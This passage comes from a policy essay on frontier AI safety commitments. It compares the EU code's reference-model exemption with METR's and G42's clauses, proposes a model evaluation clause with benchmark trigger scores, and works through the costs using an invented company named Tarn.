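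- the company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The company must also allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and what it doesn't know about the reference model. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

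These conditions would catch the hypothetical G42 model with extra training on virology, because G42 would know about the training and could foresee that it increased the risk. A follower with weaker safeguards than the reference model could also fail, because the code compares the two models' risks, not only their abilities.

G42's clause is stricter than the code in one respect, because it requires somebody to have evaluated the outside model. Under the code, a model that was on the market before July 2025 can qualify without any dangerous-capability evaluation, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A good clause would combine G42's evaluation requirement with the code's conditions for the comparison.

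The exemption is also narrower than G42's. The company no longer has to hire outside evaluators, give others free access to the model after release, or publish a summary of its report, but it must still run its own evaluations. This probably helps companies with several models of their own the most. In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a developer that shows its largest model is safe, then has little more to do for two smaller models with similar safeguards. A follower will seldom have that much information about a competitor's model. Even gpt-oss-120b came out a month after the chapter, so it would qualify only if OpenAI had put it through the full process and reported it to the AI Office.

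The code has a simpler rule for security. A company need not protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model with public weights. This makes sense, because a thief could download something better for free. The rule should also require the model to be less capable in biology and cyber, or a specialised model could go unprotected.

### Who decides and what follows

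Under METR's draft, the company measures how scores rise with training compute and extends the trend to larger models to forecast when it will reach each trigger score. Suppose a model scores 47% on a test with a trigger at 50%, and each doubling of compute has been adding eight points. The next model should reach the trigger with about 30% more compute, so the company can book evaluators before it starts the training run.

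The company shares these forecasts and its scores with its outside auditor. But under the draft, a member of the company's staff announces that a model has reached the trigger, and the auditor gets a say only after the full evaluation. It would be better to let the auditor decide at both stages, because a company that wants to delay will do so before the evaluation starts.

Once the trigger takes effect, METR's draft requires a full evaluation of the first model to cross the threshold, followed by the usual repeat evaluations after a fourfold increase in compute or six months. The company publishes each report, with sensitive details removed, within two weeks of approving it and deploying the model. An outside organisation also checks every year whether the company has followed its policy.

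The company's last decision is how it may change the clause. Under METR's draft, a committee approves changes at least two weeks before they take effect, and the company publishes them when it adopts them and keeps links to the old versions. Microsoft allows itself up to 30 days after adoption to publish material revisions. The EU code requires a version number and an explanation of every update. Under all of these rules, a company could still raise the score that triggers the clause just as its model is about to reach it.

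### A model clause

The following clause combines the better parts of these designs. It uses real benchmarks but invented scores, and a company would have to replace those scores with its auditor's measurements of a named model that had been thoroughly tested and cleared.

1. The company tests every model it trains or fine-tunes after each stage of training, at each doubling of effective compute, before any release or new internal use, and at least every three months.
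2. Before testing, it trains away the model's refusals. It gives the model the same tools, prompts and token budget as the cleared model had.
3. The clause takes effect when a model reaches any trigger score in the table, each of which is 20 points below the cleared model's score. It also takes effect if chemical or biological research data makes up more than 5% of any stage of training.
4. The named auditor reruns the tests and decides whether the clause has taken effect. The board may be stricter than the auditor but not more lenient. The company publishes the scores with every release.
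5. The company then has 90 days to complete full evaluations in biology, cyber and AI research, with at least 30 runs of each automated task. Until the auditor accepts the results, the company may not release the model, put it to new internal uses, or train any model with more than twice its effective compute.
6. If the auditor has not accepted the results after 90 days, for any reason, including the lack of a suitable test, the company stops training more capable models. It treats the model as above the capability threshold until the auditor accepts results showing otherwise.
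7. The company repeats the full evaluations after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months, whichever comes first.
8. Any change to the clause needs the approval of the auditor and the board, and 30 days' public notice with reasons. No change may raise a score or extend a deadline for a model already in training. Old versions stay online.

| Field | Test and version | Answers counted | Cleared model | Trigger |
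|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | One per question | 75% | 55% |
| Biology | LAB-Bench ProtocolQA, public multiple-choice set | Most common of 32 | 70% | 50% |
| Cyber | CyberGym, 2025 release | One attempt per task | 50% | 30% |
| AI research | LiveCodeBench version 6, problems from August 2024 to April 2025 | One attempt per problem | 70% | 50% |

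The halt in this clause lasts until the auditor has accepted the results, whereas Magic's ends as soon as the evaluations are ready to run. The main weakness is that the company pays the auditor and could choose a lenient one. Publishing the scores and settings helps, because outsiders can repeat the tests if the company releases the model's weights.

### An invented follower

Suppose a company called Tarn, with 60 employees, adopts the clause at the start of 2027. Its models score as follows.

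| Date | Model | General | Biology | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | First model, after pretraining | 38% | 34% | 6% | 21% |
| 22 February | First model, after further training | 49% | 43% | 19% | 47% |
| 7 June | Second model, after further training | 53% | 47% | 25% | 54% |

In February the first model is below every trigger, so Tarn releases it on 8 March and publishes the scores. But Tarn forecasts that the second model, with twice the compute, will probably pass 50% on LiveCodeBench. Tarn prepares its cyber and AI research evaluations in the spring, but puts off booking the biology trial because it is expensive.

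On 7 June the second model scores 54%. The auditor reruns the test, gets 53%, and rules that the clause has taken effect. Tarn can't release the model yet, and has until 5 September to finish all three evaluations. A relative trigger with a five-point margin would not have taken effect, because the best public models score close to 90%.

The cyber and AI research evaluations take five weeks. The model fails all 30 attempts to take over a simulated company network, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were 10% or more. The biology trial starts late because Tarn can't find enough volunteers, and it isn't finished by 5 September, so Tarn has to stop training its third model.

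The trial ends in late September and finds no meaningful benefit to novices. On 4 October the auditor accepts the results, training resumes, and Tarn releases the second model a week later. If the trial had found a serious benefit, Tarn would have needed the safeguards for that threshold before any release. The next full evaluations are due by 4 April 2028, or earlier if Tarn trains a model with four times the compute.

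### What the clause costs

The clause delayed Tarn's second model by 18 weeks and stopped its training for four weeks. For a small company with one product, a delay like that could easily cost more than the tests. Tarn could have avoided the four-week halt by booking the trial in February, when the forecast first showed it would need one.

The cheap tests need perhaps a few days of an engineer's time at each checkpoint, plus the auditor's fee. The biology trial is far more expensive. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, with 150 people attending 39 four-hour sessions, takes 23,400 hours of participants' time. At an assumed $25 an hour, that costs $585,000 before laboratories, materials or supervisors. Magic reported spending less than that on computing power for the training run that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model. A company in Tarn's position could start with a smaller trial,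 or with automated tests of laboratory skills, and pay for a large trial only if those results were worrying. The auditor would have to agree that the cheaper evidence was good enough.

Companies could reduce the cost by sharing a trial. If five developers each run their own, with 75 people using the model and 75 using only the internet, they need 750 participants. If they share one internet-only group, they need 450, and each company's cost for participants' time falls from $585,000 to $351,000. They could save more by testing only the strongest of the five models and, if it proves safe, letting the other four companies use it as their reference. If all five split the cost of that trial equally, each would pay $117,000 for participants' time. The owner of the strongest model would have to give the others enough information for a proper comparison, and any company whose model had special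 biological training would still need its own test.

The EU code encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. It also lets small signatories write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations, although the office doesn't have to provide it.

Public institutes could do more of the testing themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory already runs one set of tests on many developers' models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers five kinds of risk, including cyber attacks. The web version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, includes models from Google, ByteDance and xAI. The British and American institutes could offer followers a similar service before release, with priority for companies that plan to publish their weights. Based on AISI's costs, an institute that charged only its running costs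 could give a company like Tarn its 30 simulated attacks for about $1,400. Biology trials would still need people and laboratories, so a public subsidy would help small companies most with those.
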